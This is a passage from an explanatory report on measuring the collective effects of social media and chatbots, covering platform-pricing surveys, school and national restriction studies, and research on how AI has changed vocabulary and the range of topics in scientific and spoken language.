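TikTok is worth $55 a month to the average user, mainly because staying off it while others use it would leave her $79 worse off. Adding this spillover of −$79 to the $55 gives a net value of −$24. For Instagram, the value to the average user is $47, the spillover is −$53, and the net value is −$6.

Students who didn't use the platforms also wanted them gone. Bursztyn and colleagues found that these students would pay an average of $65 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people. Among users who would prefer a world without the platform, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out when asked why they still used it.

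The team calls this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product that they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-User Externalities* that the trap differs from pollution because non-users can escape the harm by becoming users. When they do, the remaining non-users are even more isolated and have more reason to join. Their survey of 25 product markets suggests that many other products also harm people who don't use them.

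The middle row of the table suggests that students would find it hard to keep an agreement to quit. Even with many of their peers gone, TikTok users would still have to be paid $39 to leave, so each would be tempted to go back. Some may like being among the few on campus who still see what the rest of the world is posting. Students would probably need some way to enforce the agreement.

### How far to trust the prices

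Bursztyn and colleagues told participants that a university's students would leave the platform together if more than two thirds of them were recruited. This never happened at any university, and the survey company's panel included only about 7% of students at the average university in the sample. The researchers acknowledge that their wording came close to deception. Participants in the Instagram survey thought on average that there was a 45% chance the students would leave together, and those who thought it more likely were no more eager to keep the platform. But each student also knew that only one person would decide for everyone, so her answer was very unlikely to matter. That makes the third price closer to a stated opinion than to the price of an actual purchase.

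Differences in how the researchers collected the prices could also create a gap between them. A student who wanted to leave TikTok on her own could delete it, so the lowest possible answer was that she needed no payment. When the question was about everyone leaving, answers could range from paying $200 to receiving $200. Careless answers could therefore raise the average for leaving individually without similarly raising the average for everyone leaving. To check this, the team assigned everyone who needed no payment the lowest value on the wider scale, as if they would have paid about $210 to leave on their own. The average value of individual access was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

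The researchers repeated the survey with map apps, which people have less reason to use just because others do, to test whether students simply dislike technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. Students valued map apps positively even when pricing their removal from everyone, but significantly less than when pricing giving up the apps by themselves while others kept them. Part of the drop for TikTok and Instagram may therefore have nothing to do with being left out.

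The Instagram result is much weaker than the one for TikTok. Only 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave, and the median user would need to be paid $10 to accept it. The average payment needed is negative because some users would pay a lot. The students' opinions also don't match these amounts well. 57% of Instagram users but only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, although TikTok users were willing to pay more to remove it from campus. The difference between a month without TikTok at one university and a world without TikTok may partly explain this mismatch.

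The sample also probably underrepresents people who like the platforms. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the pricing. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. On average, participants estimated that 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow college students, so even if everyone on campus left, many of their friends would still be using it.

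A more basic objection is that a price measures what people want, which may not be good for them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, note that many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like. They attribute about a third of social media use to addiction, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026). If they are right, some of the $55 that students require to leave TikTok compensates them for breaking a habit, and even the direct effect on their welfare could be smaller than the price suggests. Students may also be wrong about how a campus without TikTok would feel, since few of them can remember one. Researchers could test this by removing TikTok from a campus and measuring how students feel, as Allcott's team did for individuals.

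### Teenagers who stop while their friends continue

In spring 2026, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had the research company Savanta test social media restrictions on 13- to 17-year-olds in their homes. DSIT published the results in *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026). One set of families limited each app to 15 minutes a day, another blocked social media from 9pm to 7am, a third removed the apps, and a fourth changed nothing. Savanta conducted 309 interviews with teenagers and their parents before the restrictions began, and interviewed participants again after a month.

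Many teenagers said they slept better, felt calmer and spent more time with their families. They also said they felt cut off from friends, especially if they had removed the apps. The curfew was the easiest to keep, but many who followed it used their phones more before 9pm or after 7am. Teenagers often broke the 15-minute limit, sometimes because it interrupted a conversation.

These interviews can't establish how much the restrictions helped. The teenagers chose to take part, Savanta grouped them by preference, and some then followed a different group's rules. Someone who expects a curfew to help her sleep is more likely to accept one, and perhaps to report that it worked. The month also included a school holiday with good weather. Nobody monitored the teenagers' phones, so the researchers relied on what families told them.

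The pilots also tested restrictions only on teenagers whose friends were still online. DSIT cautions that these teenagers' loneliness may come from being restricted when their friends were not, and that a restriction on everyone could feel quite different. Many participants said they would find restrictions fairer if they applied to everyone.

### Whole year groups in Bradford

The IRL ("in real life") trial in Bradford, England, is designed to test this. *The IRL Trial* (2026), its entry in the ISRCTN public register of trials, describes a cluster-randomised trial in 10 to 12 secondary schools. The researchers plan to assign 30 to 36 year groups at random, half to a limit on social media and half to no limit, with at least one year group of each kind in every school. The register lists a target of 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15, while *The IRL trial*, a page by Born in Bradford, the research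 programme running the trial, lists 4,000.

Pupils in the restricted year groups install an app that allows one hour of social media a day in total and none between 9pm and 7am. The other pupils install the same app, but it only records their use. After six weeks, the researchers will compare the two groups' scores on the anxiety part of a standard questionnaire. They will also look at depression, wellbeing, sleep and bullying, and interview about 30 of the restricted pupils.

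The limit should be a large change for many pupils. Unpublished research by the Bradford team suggests that teenagers as young as 13 spend an average of three hours a day on social media, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. The limit covers TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, YouTube and several other platforms together, so pupils can't switch from one to another, as participants did in the Facebook and Instagram experiments. It leaves out WhatsApp because many families rely on it.

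The trial should come closer to measuring the total effect than any experiment on individuals, but it won't fully measure it. Restricted pupils can still use social media for an hour a day, and they may have unrestricted friends in other year groups, at other schools or among classmates who don't enrol. Having restricted and unrestricted year groups in the same school prevents differences between schools from distorting the comparison, but it also allows one group to influence the other. If unrestricted younger pupils put their phones away because restricted older ones have, the younger pupils benefit too, and the trial will underestimate the effect. Six weeks is also too short for platforms to change their design or for a town to open more youth clubs.

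The trial is large, but it may still miss a small effect. With 18 year groups of 125 pupils in each arm, the formulas above give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations if *ρ* is 0.01, or 0.23 if *ρ* is 0.05. That is two to four times the effect of leaving Facebook. These figures are rough. The researchers can detect smaller effects by adjusting for each pupil's anxiety at the start, but if pupils drop out, small effects will be harder to detect. If the trial finds no significant difference, it will rule out a large benefit for these pupils over six weeks, but not one as small as Allcott's team found in adults.

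A positive result wouldn't show whether pupils felt better because they used social media less or because their classmates did. To separate the two, researchers would need more schools and a third kind of year group, in which a random half of the pupils had the limit. Comparing the two halves would give the direct effect of the limit when half the year group has it. Comparing the half without the limit with pupils in year groups where nobody has it would give the spillover from classmates' limits.

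Families in the household pilots reported that teenagers got round the restrictions with laptops, tablets and old phones. The Bradford app runs on each pupil's smartphone, so it could record a fall in social media use when pupils have only changed devices. The researchers could use the final questionnaire to ask pupils about other devices.

The trial has no results yet. It had not begun recruiting when its register entry was last updated, on 9 July 2026. The researchers planned to enrol pupils from 7 September 2026 until 31 March 2027 and to finish their analysis by the middle of summer 2027. If the social media ban that the Prime Minister announced in June 2026 takes effect before the trial ends, pupils in the unrestricted year groups could lose access as well.

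## Social media rollouts, bans and national surveys

Researchers can rarely persuade whole schools to give up social media, but companies and governments sometimes change access for whole communities. A company may open its platform to one university a year before another, or a government may ban teenagers from holding accounts. A natural experiment treats such a rollout, ban or outage as if a researcher had assigned it. Everyone in the community gains or loses access together, so the results include people's effects on one another, which experiments on scattered individuals leave out.

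### Difference-in-differences

To measure the effect of a change, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. In this invented example, a platform opens at Ashford College in January and at Benton College a year later. Both colleges survey their students' distress each December, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| College | December before | December after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashford (gains access in between) | 30 | 36 | +6 |
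| Benton (still has no access) | 24 | 27 | +3 |

In the second survey Ashford's students score 9 points worse than Benton's, but they were already 6 points worse before the platform arrived. Ashford's own score rose by 6, but Benton's rose by 3 without the platform, perhaps because graduate jobs were getting scarcer. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (36 − 30) − (27 − 24) = 3

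This works only if Ashford's score would also have risen by 3 without the platform, an assumption called parallel trends. If Ashford also made its exams harder, and its score would have risen by 5 anyway, the platform's effect is only 1. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether the two colleges' scores moved together in earlier years. A staggered rollout also helps, because an unrelated event could produce the same pattern only if it reached each group of colleges at about the same time as the platform.

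The averages cover all students, including those who never join. At Ashford, *p*, the share of people who use the platform, rises from zero to nearly 100%, while at Benton it stays at zero. The method therefore closely estimates the platform's total effect within a college, but it misses effects that cross between colleges. If posts from Ashford upset friends at Benton and caused 1 of Benton's 3 points, the true effect at Ashford is 4.

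Staggered rollout dates can also distort the estimate. Suppose that in the second year Benton gains access, which raises distress there by 3 points, while the effect at Ashford grows from 3 points to 5. A researcher who uses Ashford as the comparison, because its access did not change that year, will subtract Ashford's 2-point rise from Benton's 3-point rise and find an effect of 1 point. Newer versions of the method avoid such comparisons.

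### Facebook's spread across US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted colleges one group at a time and required users to have a college email address. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this rollout in *Social Media and Mental Health* to estimate the platform's effect on students.

The researchers collected the dates when Facebook opened at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which listed newly admitted colleges. They combined these with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health, collected twice a year from spring 2000 to spring 2008. The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so they compared students at colleges with and without access. This comparison worked because students joined Facebook quickly. In September 2005, the first 100 colleges to get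 access had an average of 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates.

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a 2 percentage point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%, or to about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The effect grew the longer students had access, up to the two and a half years the data could cover. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

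This figure is larger than the 0.060 that Allcott's team found when individuals left Facebook in 2020, as one would expect if some of the harm comes from other people's use. But the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the spillover, because the studies also differ in participants' ages, the questions asked and the version of Facebook.

Colleges that got Facebook early were more selective, and their students were richer and had worse mental health to begin with. Difference-in-differences removes these fixed differences, but not differences in trends. Braghieri's team therefore looked for diverging trends before Facebook arrived, allowed each group of colleges its own steady trend, and tried several newer methods for staggered rollouts. They also compared students who took the same survey at the same college but had gained access to Facebook at different times. This comparison doesn't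 require different colleges to follow parallel trends, and it also showed worse mental health among students with longer access.

The researchers think that Facebook harmed students by making it easier to compare themselves unfavourably with others. The effects were larger among students who lived off campus, were poorer, or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed what students believed about how much their peers drank, but not about their use of other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time. This evidence is indirect, because a student living off campus might feel worse after seeing photographs of a party, or because her classmates now arrange parties on a site she seldom checks. The researchers found no significant evidence that the harm came from disruptive internet use, so the study gives little support to the idea that Facebook harmed students by capturing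 their attention.

The 0.085 estimate doesn't carry over to a present-day video feed. The early site had profiles and friend lists but no content feed or general photo sharing, as the blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out. Braghieri and colleagues warn that their estimates don't cover later features, and that people may learn over the years to avoid some of the harm. Early Facebook also had few close substitutes. A new app today draws much of its users' time from similar apps, so its arrival might change students' lives less, even if social media as a whole does more harm than it did in 2005.

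### Australia's minimum age of 16

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers ten platforms to be covered, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Children and parents face no penalties, and children may still watch whatever a platform shows without a login.

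The regulator is also running the official evaluation, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its main academic partner. The eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes the design. In November and December 2025, before the law took effect, the evaluators recruited and surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent. The design includes four more surveys over two years, but only about a quarter took part in the second survey. Some families also agreed to let the evaluators record phone use or link the answers to school tests and health records. The evaluators will also interview smaller groups.

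Dropout and limited phone tracking may weaken this design. The evaluators expect about half the participants to drop out at each wave, leaving 450 to 560 pairs at the end. Phone tracking, which would provide a check on what children say, had only 127 active participants at the end of May 2026, and it misses social media opened in a browser.

The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the first results, from 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered both the first survey and the second, in March and April 2026.

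| Share of children who | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| had used Pinterest in the past four weeks | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
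| said children without social media miss out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Most children who had accounts before the law kept at least one. Half of those with accounts said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over. Only 7% mentioned a VPN, a service that hides which country a user is in. Children who lost their accounts often kept watching without one. Only 3% of all the children had an account before the law and reported using no restricted platform afterward.

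The increases in messaging, gaming and Pinterest may mean that children moved to other services, but they may also have other causes. The first survey took place near the end of the Australian school year and the second during term. The evaluators attributed a rise in reported homework to this difference in timing, which could also have affected messaging. The surveys show no sign of a move to AI chatbots, which children used about as often as before.

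Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing did not change. When the evaluators asked the children how the law had affected them, 65% said it had no impact, 20% described negative effects and 12% described positive ones. Some missed group chats or felt left out, while others were relieved that fewer of their friends were online.

### What weak compliance does to the evidence

Few children stopped using social media, so these results don't show that removing it leaves wellbeing unchanged. Suppose losing every account would improve a child's wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect. If the law removed accounts from 10% of children and affected nobody else, average wellbeing would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations. A survey of 803 children would probably miss this. If children's scores in the two surveys have a correlation of 0.6, the change would have to be about 0.11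 standard deviations for the evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 1% significance level they used.

Allcott's team corrected for people who went back to Facebook by dividing the difference in mood by the difference in use, which was 0.87. The same correction would work badly in Australia. The share of children using restricted platforms fell by 4.4 percentage points, and dividing by 0.044 would make any error in the wellbeing figure about 23 times as large. The correction also assumes that the law affects only children who stop using the platforms. That seems doubtful given the last two rows of the table, since a child who never had an account may be happier once she thinks fewer of her classmates have one.

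The evaluators plan to compare children who follow the restrictions with children who don't. The two groups probably also differ in other ways, such as how closely their parents supervise them. Because they go to the same schools, the comparison measures something closer to a direct effect than a total one. One teenager told the evaluators it was unfair to miss out for following the rules when friends still had Instagram. As in the British household pilots, children who follow the rules may feel lonely only because their friends are still online.

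Even if every platform complied, the law's effect would be hard to isolate, because it started across the whole country on one day and left no Australian under-16s outside it to serve as a comparison. The eSafety Commissioner therefore expects better evidence that the law contributed to a change than that it caused one. A before-and-after comparison can also understate the law's effect. Children tend to open accounts as they get older, so without the law the share with accounts might have risen above 52.4%, and the law may have reduced it by more than 10 points.

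In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, an independent team, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), surveyed 436 people aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect, and 408 of them again about three months later. To get a comparison group, they used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below an age limit with people just above it. A teenager a month short of 16 should be much like one who turned 16 last month, so a sudden jump in social media use at that age would probably be due to the law.

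Very few participants were close enough to the age limit for this to work. The estimate for daily use is based on 49 teenagers below the limit and 38 above it. The estimated effect of the law is a cut of 5 percentage points in the share using social media every day, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a cut of 92 points to a rise of 83, which rules out almost nothing. The researchers had planned the study to detect a drop of 45 points, far larger than a poorly enforced law was likely to produce.

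The team's other figures allow a rough difference-in-differences calculation. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. Before rounding, the two changes differ by about 17 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points. This hints that the law had a larger effect than the simple comparison suggests, but daily use in the two age groups might have changed differently even without the law. The participants were also volunteers, two thirds of them from New South Wales.

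A larger sample would make both calculations more precise, but they still wouldn't estimate the total effect. Fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds share classrooms and friends, so if the law makes a whole class less absorbed in TikTok, both groups benefit and the benefit cancels out of the comparison.

Enforcement may improve. By July 2026 the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government planned to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). If one platform starts checking ages properly before the others, researchers could compare schools where most pupils had used it with schools where few had. Barnes and colleagues list several governments that plan or are considering similar limits. If countries adopt them at different dates,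 researchers could also compare countries as a staggered rollout, although countries differ from one another more than colleges do.

### What national surveys can show

National surveys cover far more people than any experiment, and some have used the same questions for decades. They can show whether distress is rising and among whom. In the United States, the number of people aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to figures cited by Braghieri and colleagues. Surveys can also show whether people who use more social media are more distressed, but it is much harder to tell from them whether social media is the cause.

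The link that a survey finds between technology use and wellbeing can depend on analysis choices, such as which questions measure each one and whether to adjust for family income. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) ran thousands of defensible combinations of these choices on surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the US and UK. This method, called specification curve analysis, stops researchers from reporting only the most striking result.

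Orben and Przybylski (2019) found that more technology use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, but it explained at most 0.4% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Regularly eating potatoes was nearly as strongly linked to low wellbeing. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) replied that this analysis combined social media with television and computers, and girls with boys. They found considerably stronger associations for girls' social media use alone.

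Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in adolescent distress since the early 2010s. His best reply to the small correlations is that they miss harms shared by users and non-users. If social media has replaced the afternoons teenagers used to spend together, a girl who stays off it still has nobody to meet. She and her friends may be equally unhappy, and a survey that compares them will then find no link. In the notation of potential outcomes, the survey compares people with different *z* at the same *p*, so it cannot detect a harm that comes from *p*.

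Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book for *Nature* in 2024, replies that distress and social media use rising together doesn't show that one caused the other. Many other things changed in those years, and distressed teenagers may turn to social media more. Researchers who have looked for large effects have mostly found small, mixed or no associations. Haidt's point about group effects explains why surveys could miss a large harm, but it isn't evidence that the harm exists. If small correlations are compatible with his theory and large ones support it, surveys of individuals can't prove it wrong.

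The Facebook rollout is better evidence on this question because it varies *p*. It supports Haidt on the direction of the effect and the importance of studying whole communities, but gives less support to the claim that social media explains most of the trend. Braghieri's team estimate, under assumptions they call relatively strong, that Facebook's introduction accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, so most of the rise would have other causes.

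Recent reviews have not settled the dispute. Capraro and colleagues (2025) asked more than 120 researchers to judge 26 claims about smartphones, social media and adolescents. Nearly all agreed that adolescents' mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use is correlated with attention problems, but they regarded the evidence on age limits as preliminary. Barnes and colleagues (2026) still describe the literature as largely correlational, with associations that are often weak and vary between people. According to the Royal Children's Hospital's *Why Early Adolescence Matters*, a new cohort study from Melbourne suggests there is value in children waiting until they are older to open accounts. A cohort study follows the same people for years, so it can show whether heavy use comes before or after distress, but not what would happen if a whole generation waited.

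### What a chatbot rollout would have to look like

If the platform in the invented example had opened at Ashford and Benton on the same day, Benton's distress would also have risen by 6 points, and the method would have given an effect of 6 − 6 = 0. It would give zero however much harm the platform did. Evaluators face this problem with chatbots and AI companions because companies often release them in most countries within days. The few exceptions are of limited use. Italy's block on ChatGPT in spring 2023 lasted about four weeks, which is too short to change how lonely people are or how they learn to write.

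To repeat the Facebook study with a companion app, researchers would need whole communities to gain access on different dates, for reasons unrelated to existing trends in residents' mental health. For example, a company could offer the app to 40 universities in random order, ten each term. The researchers would survey all the students, including those who never use the app, starting at least a year before the first launch to check whether mental health trends at the universities were already diverging.

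The company would also have to prevent students at the waiting universities from getting the app another way, as Facebook did by checking email addresses. Students would have to take up the app quickly. If only 5% joined in the first term, the change in the university's average would be very hard to detect, for the same reason that the Australian results are. The company would also need to keep the same version of the model throughout, or at least record every update, because otherwise universities that joined later would get a different product.

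Even this would show only how one more app affects students who can already use several others. It is too late to use this method to measure the effect of having chatbots at all, except perhaps among children too young to have started using them. Companies could still stagger new features, such as a memory of past conversations or a companion that starts conversations. School systems about to buy an AI tutor could draw lots to decide which schools get it first.

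## Changes in published writing, speech and research

Even without a staggered rollout of chatbots, researchers can compare public text from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Scientific papers, podcasts and online forums have dated archives that begin years earlier. These archives include the words of people who have never used a chatbot, so a change in trend at that date could reflect spillovers to non-users as well as direct use. The weakness is that researchers have to estimate what would have happened without chatbots by projecting the earlier trend forward.

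Three claims about archives of published writing, speech and research each need separate evidence, though people often conflate them: that AI use has spread, that variety has fallen, and that people are worse off. Many scientists could use AI to correct their grammar while their ideas stayed as varied as before, and papers could become more alike in wording without harming anyone.

### Counting the words that chatbots favour

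*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) measured the spread of AI-assisted writing in 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Its method comes from studies of excess mortality, which compare the number of deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. They then extended the trend between 2021 and 2022 to 2024:

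expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022, its expected share in 2024 is 13%. If 18% of abstracts in 2024 contain it, the gap is 5 percentage points. If a word was becoming rarer, the researchers assumed it would stay at its 2022 level, which makes the gap smaller than if the decline had continued. They left 2023 out of the projection because chatbots might already have affected word use that year.

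The share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Abstracts written without AI should contain the word at the expected rate, so chatbots must have helped write at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share is probably higher, since a chatbot doesn't put "potential" into every abstract it edits. To raise this lower bound, the team counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common words, such as "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. Their final estimate is that AI helped with at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

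Kobak's team also ran the method on earlier years to see how much vocabulary normally changes. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap of more than one point. Many did during the Covid pandemic, but almost all described a paper's subject matter, such as "lockdown". The words that jumped in 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that fit any subject, such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected.

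Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, get more out of the same gap. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. Of every 100 abstracts, then, 67 would have lacked the word without AI, and chatbots added it to 17 of those. Even if chatbots added "these" to every abstract they handled, they must have handled 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, of them. In general,

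share written with AI ≥ (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

The team then combined words until nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one of them, which brings the bound close to the true share. They estimate that AI helped with 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in December 2025. For 2024, they estimate 31% of abstracts, more than twice the earlier bound. The new collection, unlike the earlier one, contains only open-access papers, but Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the older formula.

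The 89% includes papers in which AI edited only one paragraph, so it isn't the share of papers that AI wrote. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The estimate also depends on projecting the 2018–2022 trend three years ahead, and in that time people may have picked up words that chatbots use often, or learned to avoid them. Still, over 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth's team, said they used AI to help them write.

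These two studies are strong evidence that AI use has spread through scientific writing, but only weak evidence about whether that writing has become less varied. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers used the marker words much less often than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025, the two groups used them about equally often. But the researchers had chosen those words because chatbots overuse them, so the groups may still differ in other ways.

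### From writing to speech

Word counts in papers can't distinguish scientists who paste in a chatbot's sentences from those who have started to write like a chatbot. Speech offers a way to tell them apart. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words such as "significant" had become more common in machine-learning conference talks as well as in papers. However, some speakers may have been reading from notes that AI wrote.

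*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines unscripted speech. Its latest version uses 824,634 podcast episodes, up to April 2026, selected with a program trained to recognise spontaneous conversation. To find the words ChatGPT favours, the researchers had GPT models polish human-written texts and noted which words the models added most.

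The researchers then built a synthetic control for each word, a weighted average of words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. They chose the weights so that the average followed the word's frequency before the release. The estimated effect is the difference between the word's frequency and this average after the release. The table gives the results for "delve".

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
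|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

Words go in and out of fashion without AI, so Yakura's team ran several checks. When they tested each of 28 earlier months as if ChatGPT had been released then, the words that the models favoured showed no rise. The actual increase was also concentrated in the words that the models favoured most. Of the top 36, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. Unlike "vaccine" in 2021 or "prompt" after 2022, these words aren't connected with any new topic.

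They also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% had noticed the pattern. This shows that a chatbot can change people's word choice, at least for a few minutes. People pick up words from one another too, but many more people can talk to the same chatbot than to the same person.

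The podcasts are good evidence that AI's influence has spread beyond the text it produces, but not that language has become less varied, because the words ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer. Use of "delve" fell below its old level once people came to see it as a sign of AI writing and newer models stopped favouring it. An evaluator who tracked only "delve" would wrongly conclude that AI's influence had ended.

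### Whether public text has become less varied

Some archives suggest a loss of variety. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied 880,000 texts of many kinds and found that writing had become more uniform although its core content stayed the same. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) reports that the ratio of different words to total words in online-course essays fell from 0.617 before ChatGPT to 0.577 at least a year afterwards. This ratio also falls as texts get longer, because writers repeat common words, so the comparison is fair only if the essays stayed about the same length.

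In other archives, however, vocabulary has become more varied. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction between 1982 and 2026, and found that vocabulary had become more varied even after allowing for length. Papers began to share more phrasing in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but by 2026 the amount had returned to its historical level. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that the average number of different words per abstract stayed between 87 and 88 from 2018 to 2023, then climbed to 98 by 2026, with little change in length.

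However, if every Korean abstract drew on the same 98 words, the collection's vocabulary would become poorer even as each abstract's became richer. Shared phrasing is the only measure in these two studies that directly compares papers with one another.

Some of the loss may also have happened before chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained programs to guess scientists' native languages from their English papers. The programs' accuracy score fell by 10 to 12 points over the whole period, but most of the drop came around 2016, when machine translation improved sharply. The further drop after chatbots arrived was not statistically significant. Having a language model rewrite the papers weakened the traces of native language much more, so heavier use of AI could still remove what is left.

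Text length can mislead studies of whether people are writing more alike. In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release and that progressives had not. He measured the average cosine similarity of embeddings of six million comments from two political forums. In November he withdrew the result and replaced the paper with *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026).

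*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that the language model Liu had used earlier scores longer comments as more alike, whatever they are about. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 comments to its first 10 words, then to its first 150. The average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones, a difference eight times the size of the effect Liu had reported. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Their similarity therefore appeared to fall until 2022 and then level off, which looked like a rise when compared with a projection of the earlier fall.

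Liu and Shu offer a simple test for this mistake. They replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group and any month, so that groups and months differed only in comment length. The scrambled data still reproduced 81% of the supposed difference between conservatives and progressives. They found the same problem in 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. There, the scrambled data fully reproduced an apparent loss of variety on technical sites after ChatGPT's release.

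The difference between the two camps disappeared when Liu compared only comments of similar length, using a model trained to judge whether sentences mean the same thing. The two camps did become more alike, but this happened between 2019 and 2022. Differences in length are less likely to distort laboratory experiments on similarity when everyone writes about the same amount, as in Doshi and Hauser's eight-sentence stories.

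### Scientists who use AI and the range of their research

What people choose to study matters more than how they word it. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. The model scored 0.875 against experts' labels, on a scale where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of these used older methods, such as programs that classify images, so the study is mainly about AI as a research tool and only slightly about chatbots.

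Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year, received 4.84 times more citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. This may be because more successful scientists adopted AI sooner, although the advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues gave each paper an embedding, drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same field, and calculated each sample's "knowledge extent":

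knowledge extent = distance from the sample's average position to its most distant paper

They repeated this 1,000 times per field. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and AI papers had a smaller extent in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. A single unusual paper can determine a sample's extent, but AI research was also more concentrated on a second measure, how evenly papers spread across topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

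Comparing AI papers with other papers doesn't establish the claim in the study's abstract that AI "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study. Suppose a field covers 100 topics, and AI lets scientists write extra papers on 20 of them. The AI papers cover fewer topics than the rest, but the field still covers all 100. Its range shrinks only if scientists abandon some of the other 80, and the comparison can't show whether they did.

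Scientists may also have adopted AI first in areas that already had plenty of data. Hao's team found that data availability was a major factor in where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity and funding hardly mattered. If the same people would have worked in those areas anyway, the 4.63% reflects where AI is useful, not a change it caused. The researchers accept that they can't fully establish causation. Tracking whether individual scientists move to data-rich topics after adopting AI could provide stronger evidence.

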